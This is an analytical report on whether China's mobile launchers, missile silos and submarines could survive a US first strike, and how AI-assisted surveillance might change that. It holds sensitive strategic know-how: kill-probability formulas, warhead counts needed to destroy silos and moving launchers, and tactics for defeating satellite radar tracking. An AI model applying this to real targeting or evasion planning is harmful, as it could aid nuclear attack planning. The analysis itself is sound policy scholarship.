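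The 2030s result assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that China is cautious in estimating how many of its warheads would work. It may also overstate how many warheads the United States could use against China. CSIS notes that American planners would probably want to keep half their deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and that an attack on China would then use up too many of the rest. They could add conventional cruise missiles, but a war over Taiwan might already have used many of those. CSIS concludes that limiting the damage from Chinese retaliation would remain very difficult, and that trying to exploit China's weakness would be dangerous.

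### Which inputs AI would change

AI could raise the chance of detecting launchers at the garrison, on the road and at the hiding place, but detection at each stage affects survival very differently. The table below applies the method to 136 launchers, using detection chances that are illustrative and do not come from Wu or CSIS. A launcher counts as found if the attacker tracks it along the road or discovers it at its hiding place, and the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the launchers it finds. Each garrison receives two warheads, which together have a 99 per cent chance of destroying everything there.

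| Situation | Chance of detection on the road | Chance of detection at the hiding place | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launchers have left their garrisons | – | – | 1 |
| Half have left | 30% | 30% | 37 |
| All have left | 30% | 30% | 74 |
| All have left, better road tracking | 60% | 30% | 48 |
| All have left, better searching of hiding places | 30% | 60% | 48 |
| All have left, both better | 60% | 60% | 33 |
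| All have left, both excellent | 90% | 90% | 15 |
| Both better, but tunnels halve the losses among launchers found | 60% | 60% | about 85 |

Better detection at the garrison hardly changes the result, because the attacker already knows where the garrisons are. AI would help there by spotting when launchers leave. Software that checks every new image for open garage doors or assembling convoys could alert the attacker within minutes, which might tempt it to strike before more launchers left. The software could also identify which vehicles the tracking system should follow.

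Better detection on the road or at the hiding place has a large effect. If the chance of detection doubled at either stage, China would lose about 26 more launchers. China's own choices matter at least as much, since it would lose 37 more if it left half its launchers at home. Strong tunnels could also cancel out a large improvement in detection, but their strength is uncertain. Wu warned that bunker-busting weapons could destroy underground shelters or block the entrances and trap the missiles inside.

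These figures are the numbers of launchers that survive until the order to retaliate. Crews would then have to drive to a launch site and prepare to fire, which would give the attacker another chance to find them. If the attacker destroyed 30 per cent of the survivors then, the number in the third row would fall from 74 to 52.

### Following a truck from orbit

An attacker needs several kinds of sensor to follow a launcher, because each has gaps. Satellite cameras can identify a vehicle, but not through clouds or in darkness. Radar works in all weather. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a picture, works well for stationary objects.

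To follow moving vehicles, a radar satellite uses a different mode. An echo from a vehicle approaching or moving away comes back at a slightly different frequency, so the radar can filter out everything stationary. The radar shows where something is moving but often not what it is. Operators must therefore first identify the launcher from a camera image, an intercepted radio message or a spy's report, and then direct the radar to it, which specialists call cueing. American planners hoped to track important vehicles "from birth to death". When a vehicle vanished, the system would mark the spot as a possible hiding place.

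Li tested this idea against an American plan of the 2000s. He assumed a fleet of 21 radar satellites 1,000 km up, each able to watch a given place for about 13 minutes before the next took over. He found that a driver moving at 20 km/h could break the track in several ways:

- **Cover beside the road.** A row of three-storey buildings three metres from the truck hides it from any satellite lower than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also can't detect moving vehicles when it is nearly overhead, so it would have less than a one-in-four chance of seeing the truck. Trees on both sides of the road would hide it almost completely.
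- **Direction of travel.** A truck moving across the radar's line of sight produces no change in frequency. On a straight road it could disappear for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres. If this happened at a busy junction, the radar could not tell which of the vehicles that reappeared was the launcher.
- **A flat-sided cover.** A metal box with slightly tilted sides would reflect the radar beam away from the satellite. A smaller echo shortens the distance at which the radar can see the truck, so the attacker needs more satellites. Reducing the echo to a fifth of its normal strength raises the number from 21 to 50, and reducing it to a fiftieth raises it to 200. At the theoretical limit, the attacker would need 2,139.

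Li concluded that simple countermeasures would defeat continuous tracking from space. MacDonald reached a similar conclusion in *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that simulated satellite fleets and nuclear attacks. MacDonald estimated that tracking launchers would take at least 50 radar satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap or existing countermeasures could still defeat the satellites. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argued that scholars had vastly underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they assumed that launcher crews would operate badly.

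The objection about numbers has weakened since then. Korda describes large satellite fleets that now photograph the globe with unprecedented precision. Li acknowledged that a bigger fleet would also help with one of the problems he identified, because if several satellites watch the same road from different directions, at least one is likely to have a good view. But most of these fleets take photographs rather than track targets continuously. If the photographs are an hour apart, a truck moving at 40 km/h can reach any point within 40 km by road before the next one.

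AI would help most in tracking launchers where the data are ambiguous. After a launcher passes through a busy junction, software could compare the speeds and sizes of the vehicles that emerge, check them against the next photograph and estimate which one is the launcher. It could also learn which routes a brigade tends to use. But no software can recover a radar echo that trees or a tunnel blocked. China can use similar tools to avoid detection. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a route planner could look for the roads and times with the poorest coverage.

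Hiding in one place is also risky, because maintenance visits or radio messages could eventually reveal the site. Li therefore recommended that China occasionally move a few launchers in peacetime, in cloudy weather and without warheads, and send the warheads separately when needed. Under the table's assumptions, keeping 14 of the 136 launchers hidden at all times would raise the number expected to survive a surprise attack from about one to nine. It would also avoid a sudden dispersal in a crisis, which Li feared could appear threatening.

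### The minutes between sighting and impact

Finding a launcher is useful only if the weapon arrives before it has moved too far. Li assumed that a missile fired from an American submarine 4,000 km away takes 14 minutes to arrive. A launcher driving at 40 km/h covers about nine kilometres in that time, while a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within about 2.9 km. The attacker would have to bombard the whole area the truck could have reached. If the roads are dense, Li's formula is:

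Warheads needed = πR² / 2r²

R is the distance the launcher could have travelled since it was last sighted, and r is the distance at which a warhead destroys it. Because R is squared, doubling that time quadruples the number of warheads needed to destroy the launcher.

| Time from last sighting to impact | Warheads needed at 20 km/h | Warheads needed at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 4 | 16 |
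| 30 minutes | 19 | 76 |
| 60 minutes | 76 | 304 |

The 14 minutes cover only the flight. The attacker must also confirm the sighting, obtain an order and launch. If those steps take 16 minutes, the second row applies. Software like the Maven system used in Iran could shorten the work before the order, but not the flight or a president's deliberation.

An attacker that could predict a launcher's route would need even fewer warheads. If it knew which road the launcher would take, and in which direction, two warheads would cover all nine kilometres that the launcher could travel in 14 minutes. A single accurate warhead may be enough to destroy a parked launcher that is not in a tunnel. An attacker would therefore do better to track launchers to their hiding places than to strike them on the move.

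Li concluded that several hundred American warheads could probably destroy all of China's DF-31 launchers if the United States knew where each one was, but he assumed a force of only 20. China now has 136. Attacking them all with 16 warheads each would take 2,176, more than the 1,770 or so warheads of every type that the United States has deployed. At eight each, Li's figure for the average density of China's roads at the time, it would still take 1,088, more than half of those deployed. The launchers have this protection only while they keep moving.

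Chinese crews would also be short of time. In one exercise that Li cites, preparing a missile for launch took 27 minutes, almost twice the flight time of the American missile. Newer units may be faster, but a crew that began preparing when the attack started would probably have to survive it before firing. In another exercise, crews fitted the warheads on the fifth day after an imagined attack and simulated the launch on the eighth. If retaliation took that long, the surviving launchers would have to stay hidden for days while the attacker searched for them.

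### Some survivors or none

Kristensen and colleagues judge that even a large nuclear power could not prevent some retaliation, because China's launchers are dispersed in tunnels across vast mountainous areas. CSIS estimated that at most 22 launchers would survive a strike on an alerted force. Both claims hold if between one and 22 launchers survive.

Analysts differ over which situation matters most. Kristensen and colleagues expect a nuclear attack to follow rising tension or a conventional war, which would give China time to disperse its launchers and fit the warheads. CSIS's finding of very low survival in peacetime applies to a surprise attack. Wu's definition of assured retaliation requires a state to survive that worst case, and China's mobile force does not meet that requirement.

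Even a few surviving warheads matter greatly to a leader considering a first strike. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that an attacker would have to destroy very nearly 100 per cent of the enemy's weapons to be safe. In the CSIS result, fewer than 30 warheads survive, each with a yield of 425 kilotons, and CSIS calls their effect on American cities devastating. Planners who value damage limitation would still rather face 30 warheads than 190. Supporters of a larger American missile defence also hope to intercept a force that small, and if the defences worked, no warheads might get through.

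AI alone is unlikely to let an attacker destroy every launcher once they have dispersed. Suppose it gave the attacker a 90 per cent chance of finding each launcher on the road and another 90 per cent chance at its hiding place, and the attacker fired two warheads at every launcher it found, destroying 99 per cent of them. On average, about three of the 136 would still survive, and the chance that none did would be about one in 15. The chance of destroying them all would rise if one breakthrough exposed every hiding place at once. The attacker would also need to know that 136 was the right number. The Pentagon counts 550 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles, 75 more than Kristensen and colleagues do, although unfinished silos may explain some of the difference.

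The launchers are much more vulnerable before they disperse. If all 136 were in their 12 garrisons and each garrison received two warheads, none would survive in almost nine cases out of ten, even without AI. China would then have to rely on any launchers away from base, and on its silos, submarines and bombers. The greatest danger to the mobile force may therefore be an attacker that sees the launchers starting to disperse and thinks it has only hours to act.

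## China's missile silos and the move to launch on warning

Since 2020 China has built 320 silos in its northern deserts, more than twice the number of its mobile launchers that can reach the continental United States. The silos are visible in commercial satellite images, so an attacker doesn't need AI to find them. They add little to China's second-strike capability if China waits for an attack to land before launching their missiles, but would add far more if it launched before the attacking warheads arrived. There is good evidence that China wants to be able to do this, but much weaker evidence that it could do so today.

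### The silo fields

Kristensen and colleagues have mapped three fields:

| Field | Location | Silos | Area (sq km) | Underground facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | Gansu province | 120 | 1,110 | One, still under construction in March 2026 |
| Hami | Eastern Xinjiang | 110 | 1,030 | Two, finished in 2022 and 2023 |
| Yulin | West of Ordos, Inner Mongolia | 90 | 830 | None found |

The silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker can't destroy two with one warhead. They are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which means an attack on them would probably have to be nuclear.

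China is building another 30 silos in the mountains of its central and eastern provinces for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuel missile, which will raise the number of DF-5 silos from 18 to 48. One version of the DF-5 can carry up to five warheads.

The Pentagon said in its 2025 report on China's military that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos in the three northern fields with DF-31-family missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though crews could have loaded missiles between satellite passes. Their own estimate of 620 warheads doesn't confirm that claim, because they could match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

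Construction continues at all three fields, and they may be years from full operation. If China eventually puts a single-warhead missile in every new northern silo, its intercontinental missiles will carry about 600 warheads, up from just over 400 now.

### The chance of destroying a silo

Whether a silo survives depends on whether a warhead lands close enough to destroy it, and analysts estimate the chance of that with this formula:

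Chance that one warhead destroys the silo = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

LR is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the silo. It depends on the warhead's power and the silo's strength. CEP, or circular error probable, measures accuracy as the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. If LR and CEP are equal, one warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo.

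Suppose a warhead has a lethal radius (LR) of 200 metres and a CEP of 100 metres. These are round numbers for illustration, since the true strength of China's silos is secret. The silo's chance of surviving is 0.5 raised to the power (LR/CEP)², which is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, so one warhead has about a 94 per cent chance of destroying it. If a second warhead has the same chance and its errors are independent, the silo survives both about 0.4 per cent of the time.

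The table applies the formula to all 320 silos for three levels of accuracy, with the lethal radius fixed at 200 metres.

| CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Survivors, one warhead each | Survivors, two warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 50% | 160 | 80 |
| 133 m | 79% | 67 | 14 |
| 100 m | 94% | 20 | 1 |

Accuracy matters much more than explosive power because a warhead's lethal radius grows only with the cube root of its power. Halving the CEP therefore improves the odds of destroying a silo as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

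CSIS took its figures for accuracy and silo strength from earlier technical studies and got results close to the bottom row of the table. It expected no silo missiles to survive an American strike in 2025. For 2035, it expected no more than two or three to survive, even if China had filled the new fields with missiles that already carried warheads.

A real attack would probably destroy fewer silos than the formula predicts. The first explosion at a silo might throw the second warhead off course. And if one attacking warhead in ten failed to arrive or explode, about eight of the 320 silos would survive in the bottom row instead of one, which is still very few.

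### Using up the attacker's warheads

An attacker would still need many warheads to destroy the silos. Miles (2023), in *Implications of China's Nuclear Expansion for Strategic Stability*, assumed two warheads for each hardened silo and put the number of warheads on deployed American missiles at about 1,300. If the United States held back half of them to deter Russia, as CSIS assumed, it would have about 650 to use against China.

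| Silos attacked | Number of silos | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 that the Pentagon thinks are loaded, plus 18 older DF-5 silos | 118 | 236 |
| All 320 northern silos, plus 18 older DF-5 silos | 338 | 676 |
| All silos once China finishes the new DF-5 sites | 368 | 736 |

Attacking every silo would take more than the 650 available warheads, so no missile warheads would be left for the mobile launchers' garrisons, submarine bases or airfields. A surprise attack would be even harder. Miles assumed that only about half of America's missile submarines are at sea at any time, which would leave about 850 missile warheads ready to fire. Half of those would cover only 212 silos.

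The United States could also use bombers, but they take hours to arrive. It could move warheads from storage onto its missiles, though China might notice the preparations. Or it could aim only one warhead at each silo. With the 100-metre CEP, about 20 missiles would survive if all 320 northern silos were full, or about six if only 100 were.

Empty silos protect China too, as long as the attacker can't tell which ones they are. If the United States knew which 100 of the northern silos held missiles, it could ignore the other 220 and save 440 warheads. Those 440 could cover 55 more moving launchers at eight warheads each, the lower figure from the previous section. AI could help an attacker by searching years of satellite images for signs of loading, but China could make empty silos look loaded by sending crews and vehicles to them.

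The exchange also depends on the type of missile in the silo. An attacker that uses two warheads to destroy a DF-31 carrying one loses more warheads than it destroys, but the same two warheads could destroy five on a DF-5. This is why strategists have traditionally considered silo missiles with several warheads destabilising. Miles argued that they aren't, provided that each side also has enough weapons that the other can't target. Fewer silos would then mean fewer targets, which each side could cover without building more warheads.

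Miles also estimated that the survivable share of China's force could fall from about 80 per cent to about 35 per cent if China filled 300 silos and put several warheads on missiles throughout its force. But this estimate assumed that all mobile launchers and submarines would survive, whereas CSIS found that very few launchers would survive a surprise attack. If CSIS is right, China would depend more on the silos because the rest of its force would be less safe than Miles assumed.

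China is also building around the Hami silo field. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, a Reuters investigation by Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), reported more than 80 pads that mobile launchers or air-defence batteries could use. The pads surround two octagonal bases about 140 and 230 km from the silos, according to the fuller text in The Jerusalem Post. Railheads link the bases to the field, and buried conduits that may hold fibre-optic cables run out to the pads.

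Five scholars told Reuters that the sites could support China's nuclear forces, but they did not know which weapons China would put there. Air defences might stop bombers or cruise missiles, but ballistic warheads are far harder to stop. If some of the pads are for mobile missiles, an attacker would have more places to search or bombard.

### Why China built the silos

Explanations differ over whether China wants the silos mainly to survive an attack, to gain status or to get its way over Taiwan. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a paper for an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the debate:

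- **Survivability.** Fiona Cunningham, a scholar of China's nuclear strategy, argues that China still wants assured retaliation and has only changed the means. David Logan and Phillip Saunders, who study China's military, also think that it seeks a survivable force in response to American weapons. Li Bin of Tsinghua University thinks China is responding to what it sees as American efforts to undermine strategic stability.
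- **Status and domestic politics.** The Center for Global Security Research, the institute that published Cheng's paper, sees the build-up as part of Xi Jinping's plan to expand national power. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment adds that Xi's circle has become so closed and so concerned with loyalty that few experts can question the expansion.
- **Taiwan.** The analyst Gerald Brown argues that a stronger nuclear force would deter foreign intervention and give China more freedom to fight a conventional war over the island.

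Survivability may still have been a motive for building the silos, although CSIS calls silos a poor choice for surviving a disarming strike. They make more sense if China expects them to absorb warheads or intends to fire their missiles on warning. The timing also supports this motive. China's missile force ordered more research on early warning counterstrike in 2010, when the arsenal was small and vulnerable, according to Defence24's *Launch on warning*. That was a decade before work on the silo fields began.

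Prestige is a less convincing explanation for the silos. Kristensen and colleagues note that Beijing has barely acknowledged them, although a country seeking prestige would normally show off what it had built. China did parade its newest nuclear missiles in September 2025, so prestige may explain some of the weapons better than it explains the silo fields.

The Taiwan explanation is compatible with the others. If China were sure that some of its missiles would survive, it could take more risks in a conventional war, whether or not it had built them for that purpose. The buildup is therefore not enough to show that China plans to threaten nuclear use over Taiwan. Exercises in which China fires nuclear weapons first would be evidence of such a plan, but Cheng found none. Cheng also doubts that China is seeking parity with the United States. Even the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon once projected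 for 2035 would be less than half the current American stockpile.

### Signs of an early warning counterstrike posture

To launch on warning, a state needs sensors that can detect an attack, missiles that can fire within minutes, and a chain of command that can decide and send the order in time. Logan and Saunders (2025) concluded in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* that China had all three in rudimentary form.

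The first warning would come from satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. In 2019 the Pentagon said China had at least one, and by early 2025 it thought there were probably five. CSIS counted three in 2025. China says they are communications satellites. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's latest report, China can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert commanders within three to four minutes.

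Ground radars would then track the approaching warheads. Defence24 reports that Logan and Saunders counted at least seven large radars at six sites, with a range of about 4,000 km according to Chinese sources. The network has little redundancy, and losing one satellite could blind it. The radars also support missile defence and conventional operations. If the United States attacked them in a war over Taiwan, China might think a nuclear strike was coming next.

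China has also practised firing quickly. Kristensen and colleagues report that during an exercise in November 2021, commanders told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would hit it in five minutes. The usual procedure was to evacuate, but the battalion commander ordered the crew to fire from where it was. Defence24 describes another exercise, in which a brigade fired its missile and scattered its equipment a minute before the simulated warheads arrived. Yang Chengjun, a retired strategist from China's missile force, claimed that reaction times had fallen "from days and hours to minutes".

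Tests of the silo missiles also suggest a move to launch on warning. The Pentagon disclosed that China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, after a similar test in September 2023 (Liang 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*). The Pentagon took the later test as a sign that China could fire several silo missiles rapidly. A state that planned to retaliate hours or days after an attack would have less reason to practise rapid launches.

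The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by China's Academy of Military Science, said that China could counterattack after it was certain that the enemy had launched nuclear missiles but before they exploded. The 2020 edition dropped that passage but said that the missile force keeps a relatively high alert level in ordinary times. Cheng reads the change as a sign that China wants faster forces without committing to launch before the enemy's warheads explode.

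The Chinese government is vaguer. In November 2025, its State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a policy paper that announced improvements in strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. Liang observed that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. A country could want early warning simply to move its leaders and launchers to safety.

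### The case that the shift is unproven

Kristensen and colleagues accept most of these facts but think they could equally describe a force that disperses and fires quickly in a crisis, without necessarily launching on warning. China has kept DF-5s in silos for decades and intended to arm and launch them in a crisis before an attacker could destroy them. The new sensors might also support a future missile defence system. The report of the 2021 exercise didn't say whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles.

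Logan and Saunders also concluded that China did not appear to have shifted to a launch-on-warning posture yet, even though the parts were in place. Cheng judged that China was probably adopting one, but could not say how many silos it would include or how much certainty leaders would demand before firing. Both judgements could be right, since China could be moving towards the posture without having completed the shift. The best evidence of a completed shift would be nuclear warheads on the silo missiles in peacetime, because the missiles could not deliver a nuclear strike on warning without them.

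China has a strong incentive to complete the shift to launch on warning. Suppose 100 of its 320 silos hold missiles with one warhead each. If China waits out an attack that puts two warheads on every silo, fewer than one missile would survive on average at the 100-metre CEP. If it launches in time, all 100 escape and the attacker has used 640 warheads on empty silos. AI that made China's mobile launchers easier to track would add to this incentive, because China would have fewer hidden weapons to fall back on.

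### No first use and false alarms

China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and Chinese officials disagree about whether launching on warning would break that promise. The 2013 textbook said it would not, because the enemy would already have launched. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said in 2019 that it would, and urged all nuclear states to abandon the practice. The 2025 policy paper commits China to striking only after it is attacked, without saying whether an attack begins when missiles launch or when they land.

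If China fired nuclear weapons at the United States because of a false alarm, it would have used them first, even if its leaders believed they were retaliating. A warning system also can't detect whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, so China could launch nuclear weapons in response to a conventional US missile. The United States could then respond with a nuclear attack.

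To limit this danger, the United States requires confirmation from two different kinds of sensor before it launches on warning. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, found that China has the satellites and radars for such a rule but probably has not adopted one. They cited a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found more concern about missing a real attack than about false alarms. Some Chinese analysts hope that AI will separate real alarms from false ones without slowing the response. Richter and Tom acknowledged that China's secrecy makes high confidence impossible.

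Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack would use up much of the time China has to respond. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so a satellite alert four minutes after launch would leave commanders about 26 minutes. Radars with a range of 4,000 km could confirm the attack only about ten minutes before impact, because a warhead travels at about seven kilometres a second. Li assumed a 14-minute flight for a submarine's missile, which would leave only ten minutes after the alert to decide, send the order and launch.

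### Warheads, orders and officers

China could not launch on warning if its warheads were in a depot. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it keeps most of them in regional storage sites and a central one in the Qinling mountains. Each regional missile base has a unit that stores and moves warheads, possibly by rail as well as by road. Personnel probably fit the warheads to missiles at the silo fields. The underground facilities at Yumen and Hami might hold warheads, which would shorten the journey, but nobody outside China has confirmed what they contain.

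The Washington Times (2026) described a report that found weaknesses in this system. Some facilities use outdated computers that an enemy could attack, and China's missile force relies on foreign equipment for some nuclear handling. The report also found that the force has made significant progress.

A second obstacle is strict political control, which Wu said China's leaders had put ahead of survivability. Cunningham (2020) traced that control to 1967, when China set the priorities for its nuclear command system. Units still act only on orders from the Central Military Commission, the body led by Xi that commands the armed forces. Analysts describe six alert stages that the force would go through before launch, with the formal order coming last. That sequence suits a crisis that builds over days much better than a surprise attack.

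Defence24 reports that a launch order must come from both the commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership. Assembling both within half an hour would be nearly impossible. Leaders could approve a response in advance, but then someone would have to stop it if the alarm proved false, and perhaps only Xi could do so. Cheng expects Xi to be reluctant to give officers authority to launch, because Xi has concentrated power and doubts the military's reliability.

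Those doubts have led to repeated purges. In July 2023 Xi removed the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and replaced them with generals from the navy and air force. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) reports that China removed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, that October and suspended the military's political chief, Miao Hua, in November 2024. He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission, was missing from important meetings by early 2025. If the purges have made Xi unwilling to hand over warheads in normal times, as Kristensen and colleagues suspect, the missiles in the loaded silos are not ready to fire.

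Corruption may also have damaged the silos. American intelligence concluded in early 2024 that some had lids that would not open properly for a launch. That April and May, Kristensen and colleagues saw camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to hide repairs. The covers were too low for crews to load missiles under them. The Pentagon thinks the corruption investigation probably prompted the repairs and so made the silo force more ready.

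If China fits warheads to its silo-based missiles only in a crisis, the silos could be ready to launch on warning during a long confrontation but not in normal times. Loading the warheads could look threatening, as a sudden dispersal of mobile launchers could, and American software that monitors the silo fields for open lids and warhead convoys might detect it within hours.

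## Chinese and American missile submarines

A missile submarine on patrol can survive without a hardened silo or a warning satellite because an attacker can't target it without knowing where it is. America's 14 boats are very hard to find because they patrol oceans that no navy has a practical way to search. China's six boats are noisier, spend less time at sea and stay mostly near home, where American and allied forces already try to follow them. AI will probably make both fleets somewhat easier to find, but the published evidence suggests that distance, noise and geography will matter more than AI.

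### The two fleets

| | China: Type 094 (Jin class) | United States: Ohio class |
|---|---|---|
| Boats | 6 | 14 |
| Missile tubes per boat | 12 | 20 under New START |
| Missile range | JL-2: 7,200 km; JL-3: about 10,000 km | Trident II: more than 7,400 km |
| Warheads | 72 if each missile carries one | About 900 |
| Boats at sea | Usually one, with gaps | About half |
| Patrol areas | South China Sea, Yellow Sea, perhaps parts of the East China and Bohai Seas | Atlantic and Pacific Oceans |
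| Successor | Type 096 | Columbia class |

The American warhead figure comes from Miles's assumptions about deployed missiles, which imply about 450 warheads at sea and 450 in port, or roughly 64 for each boat on patrol. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one boat could carry as many as 200. American intelligence has said that the JL-3 can carry several warheads, but has not said that China has fitted it with more than one. A Type 094 with one warhead per missile would carry 12, if it carries any in peacetime.

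The Pentagon says that China began "near-continuous" missile submarine patrols in 2021. Kristensen and colleagues take this to mean that one boat is at sea some of the time, which matches what they see in satellite images. On 8 March 2026 the images showed four of China's six boats at Longpo, their base on Hainan Island, and the other two at a shipyard in the north. An attack that day would have caught the whole fleet in port. Longpo has a tunnel into a mountain that can shelter a submarine, but the tunnel's entrance is visible from space.

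Estimates of how noisy Chinese missile submarines are vary widely. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first Type 094s were two orders of magnitude louder than the quietest American and Russian missile submarines. If that means 100 times the sound power, a sonar could hear them at about ten times the distance, because sound in open water weakens roughly with the square of distance.

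Other evidence on the Type 094 is less unfavorable. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, a study of Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines, Stefanick (2025) noted that US naval intelligence rated the Type 094 in 2009 as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. Chinese sources rated it as quiet as the American Los Angeles class, which was about as quiet as the Akula. The two newest Type 094s also have hull changes that analysts link to quieting. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the Chinese boats were not loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began.

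China's next design, the Type 096, should be quieter, and some experts think it could match Russia's newest missile submarines. Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, the head of US naval intelligence, expects it to enter service between the late 2020s and the 2030s. He says in *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (2026) that it will carry a new missile, the JL-4, that can reach large parts of the United States from protected waters. Delays may explain why China is still building the older Type 094. The War Zone's *China's Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile Test In The Pacific Is A Big Deal* (2026) cites reports of two more under construction.

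Stefanick judges that the Ohio boats are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world. The Columbia class should be even harder to detect. The US Navy plans at least 12 Columbia boats with 16 missile tubes each. According to McGeehan's *Emerging Threats to Future Sea Based Strategic Deterrence*, they are due to serve until about 2080, so their designers must guess what sensors will be able to do more than half a century from now.

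### The July 2026 launch

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile with a dummy warhead about 7,300 km into the South Pacific. China had usually tested such missiles on steep, high paths that ended on its own territory (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *China's Full-Range SLBM Test in the Pacific*, 2026). This one flew the kind of path it would follow in a war. It was apparently the first long-range missile flight from a submarine that China had publicly acknowledged since 1982, according to Erickson's *China's Nuclear Submarine Development Quest* (2026).

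China did not name the missile it tested. A post on the military's X account showed the JL-2 and the JL-3 side by side, an ambiguity that Pacific Forum's *China's submarine-launched missile test* (2026) considered deliberate. Kristensen and colleagues think it was a JL-2 flying its maximum range for the first time. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator quoted in Global Times' *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026), thought it was a missile from the September 2025 parade with a range of more than 8,000 km. A JL-2 test would mean China fired a missile that the Pentagon believes its submarines no longer carry, while a JL-3 would have flown well short of its estimated range.

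From waters near China, a JL-2 can reach Alaska, Hawaii and Guam, but not the continental United States. A JL-3 can reach the north-western states from northern Chinese waters such as the Bohai Sea, but not from the South China Sea. To hit Washington, DC, the submarine would first have to sail past north-eastern Japan. Brookes testified that the JL-3 can reach "portions of the U.S." from inside the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. These ranges are consistent with his testimony, since the Bohai Sea lies inside that chain and he may have been counting Alaska and Hawaii.

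China's warnings to ships and aircraft suggest that it planned another launch that day from the Bohai Sea. Liang reported in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* (2026) that China cancelled the launch, and CSIS could not explain the cancellation in *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* (2026). Launching from the Bohai Sea would have let China practise firing from the waters that matter most for reaching the American mainland.

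Naval News' *China's Pacific SLBM Test Signals Shift Toward Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* (2026) describes the launch as a step towards keeping a submarine at sea all the time. Zhang went further and said it proved that China could retaliate from anywhere in the western Pacific. The flight is good evidence that the missile works and that a crew can fire it from under water, but no evidence that a submarine could reach its launch area without an American submarine following it.

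### How navies find submarines

Navies have several ways to detect a submerged submarine:

- **Passive sonar** is a set of underwater microphones that pick up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener, but it gives only the direction of a sound, so the listener must manoeuvre or compare several bearings to work out the distance. The microphone array must also be large, because the low-frequency sounds that travel farthest have long wavelengths.
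- **Active sonar** sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. It works against quiet submarines, but the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can hear the echo, and so has time to turn away. Hull coatings also absorb part of the pulse.
- **Magnetic sensors** pick up the small distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with roughly the cube of distance. A sensor 1,000 times as sensitive would therefore detect a submarine only about ten times as far away, even if natural magnetic noise did not interfere.
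- **Wake detection** looks for the disturbance a submarine leaves in the water, which radar satellites can sometimes see at the surface. Stefanick found no evidence that it works reliably against missile submarines that move slowly at great depth.

Passive sonar has been the most important method for detecting submarines, but it is becoming less effective as submarines get quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either having detected the other.

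An attacker can avoid the search by waiting outside a port and following each submarine as it leaves. This is partly how American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, kept track of the Soviet fleet. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". According to CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, this advantage began to shrink in the mid-1970s, after a spy ring led by John Walker revealed to the Soviet Union how noisy its submarines were and it learned to make them quieter.

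To follow another submarine using only passive sonar, a submarine must be quieter than its target or fast enough to manoeuvre around it without being detected. Stefanick concluded that long covert trailing is unreliable without one of these advantages. He thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the lead over China and Russia that it once had over the Soviet navy.

Navies can also listen for submarines in narrow passages. The Miyako Strait, a gap about 250 km wide between Japanese islands, is the main route from China's northern waters to the open Pacific, and Japan and the United States have sensors there. Chinese researchers have calculated how far away a long seabed array and a towed array could detect a submarine in the strait. They used the arrays' published characteristics and a model of how sound travels in the area, so their results are predictions rather than measurements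 from trials with a real submarine.

### What AI adds

AI's clearest contribution is to passive sonar, where software must decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint sound is a submarine or background noise. The software has to catch real submarines without flooding its operators with false alarms, and a neural network trained on recordings might do this better than older methods. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. He called the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

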